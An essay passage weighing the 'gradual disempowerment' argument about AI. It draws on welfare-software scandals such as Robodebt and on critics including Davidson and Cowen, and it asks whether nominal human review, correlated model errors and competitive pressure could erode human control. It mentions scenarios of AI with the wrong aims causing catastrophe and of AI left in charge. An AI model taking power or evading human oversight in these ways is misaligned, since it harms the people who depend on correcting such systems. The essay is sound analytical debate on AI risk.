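Australia stopped Robodebt and repaid the money, the Dutch government resigned over childcare benefits, and Michigan changed its law. Jedlička thinks predictions of gradual decline leave out such responses. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and treat people as passive onlookers. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters who sought protective rules on AI in 2023. He also expects displaced professionals to organise more effectively than earlier workers did.

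In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, the critic Kulveit was replying to, adds that slow problems leave time to respond. He expects that people will understand the danger better once it begins, will have strong reasons to resist, and may have capable AI to help them. A sudden seizure of power by AI or a small group would leave no such time, so he considers work on those risks more urgent.

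Recovery from the welfare scandals required claimants who knew that the office had taken their money, and lawyers, judges, journalists and ombudsmen who could examine the evidence without relying on the software that had produced the error. If the claimant's adviser, the tribunal and the newspaper all used models similar to the office's, they might make the same mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can always correct another, because wealth influences politics, politics shapes the economy, and both shape culture. People might also complain less about a loss of influence that left nobody with an unexplained debt.

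That reply weakens the comparison with past scandals but does not show that recovery will fail. Courts and newspapers have not yet lost their independent judgement in the way it assumes. Jedlička also describes obstacles to recovery. Early choices can become hard to reverse, and people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend those companies. Even the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. His historical cases suggest that resistance is likely, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would succeed.

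### Do many weak reviews add up?

People might keep their overall influence even if nominal review is common. Suppose 1,000 offices each approve whatever their software proposes, and each program is equally likely to be slightly too harsh or slightly too lenient. The numbers of harsh and lenient offices would usually differ by only about 30. If all 1,000 bought the same flawed model, they would all err in the same direction. Shared budget pressures could produce a similar result even with different models.

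In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and checks and balances. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against one person. He also sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people.

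The insurers in the earlier example do not need to collude, though. If each drops its review to save money, patients lose that protection everywhere, and competition makes the problem worse. Cowen is right that Kulveit and colleagues need to show how strong such shared pressures are. The welfare scandals cannot settle this. The software in all three was too harsh on claimants, but that is why they became scandals, and software that wrongly paid people would have drawn fewer complaints.

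Differences between countries also make a single worldwide loss of control less likely. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour and welfare protections to absorb some of the shock, while China's government may restrict AI for its own reasons. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats human control as a matter of degree and focuses on what people can no longer do. On that view, a country might lose effective control of benefit decisions but keep control of its schools. Such losses could be serious without amounting to general disempowerment.

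Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that AI is so unusual. They see it as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). In their essay, they expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. That would keep people involved, but if the new jobs resemble the benefits clerk's, the problem would not show up in employment figures.

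Davidson thinks that, if AI does what its owners want, the people who own it or lead powerful states will keep their power. He thinks that everyone losing power despite such obedient AI is roughly a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that rivalry could still push leaders into bargains that give them wealth and power now and leave AI in charge later. Davidson's argument is stronger, since a few leaders have both the means and the motive to coordinate. But the difference is small for claimants, because their votes and the clerk's signature would have little influence in either case.

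Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since reliable AI might govern better than selfish or incompetent people, and keeping it out could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues regard laws that require human oversight as only a stopgap. Such a law removes one pressure to drop oversight, because every competitor has to pay for it, but it would add nothing in the benefits office, where a person already signs each decision. The office would need caseworkers who can still decide a claim without the software to judge whether the software deserves its authority.
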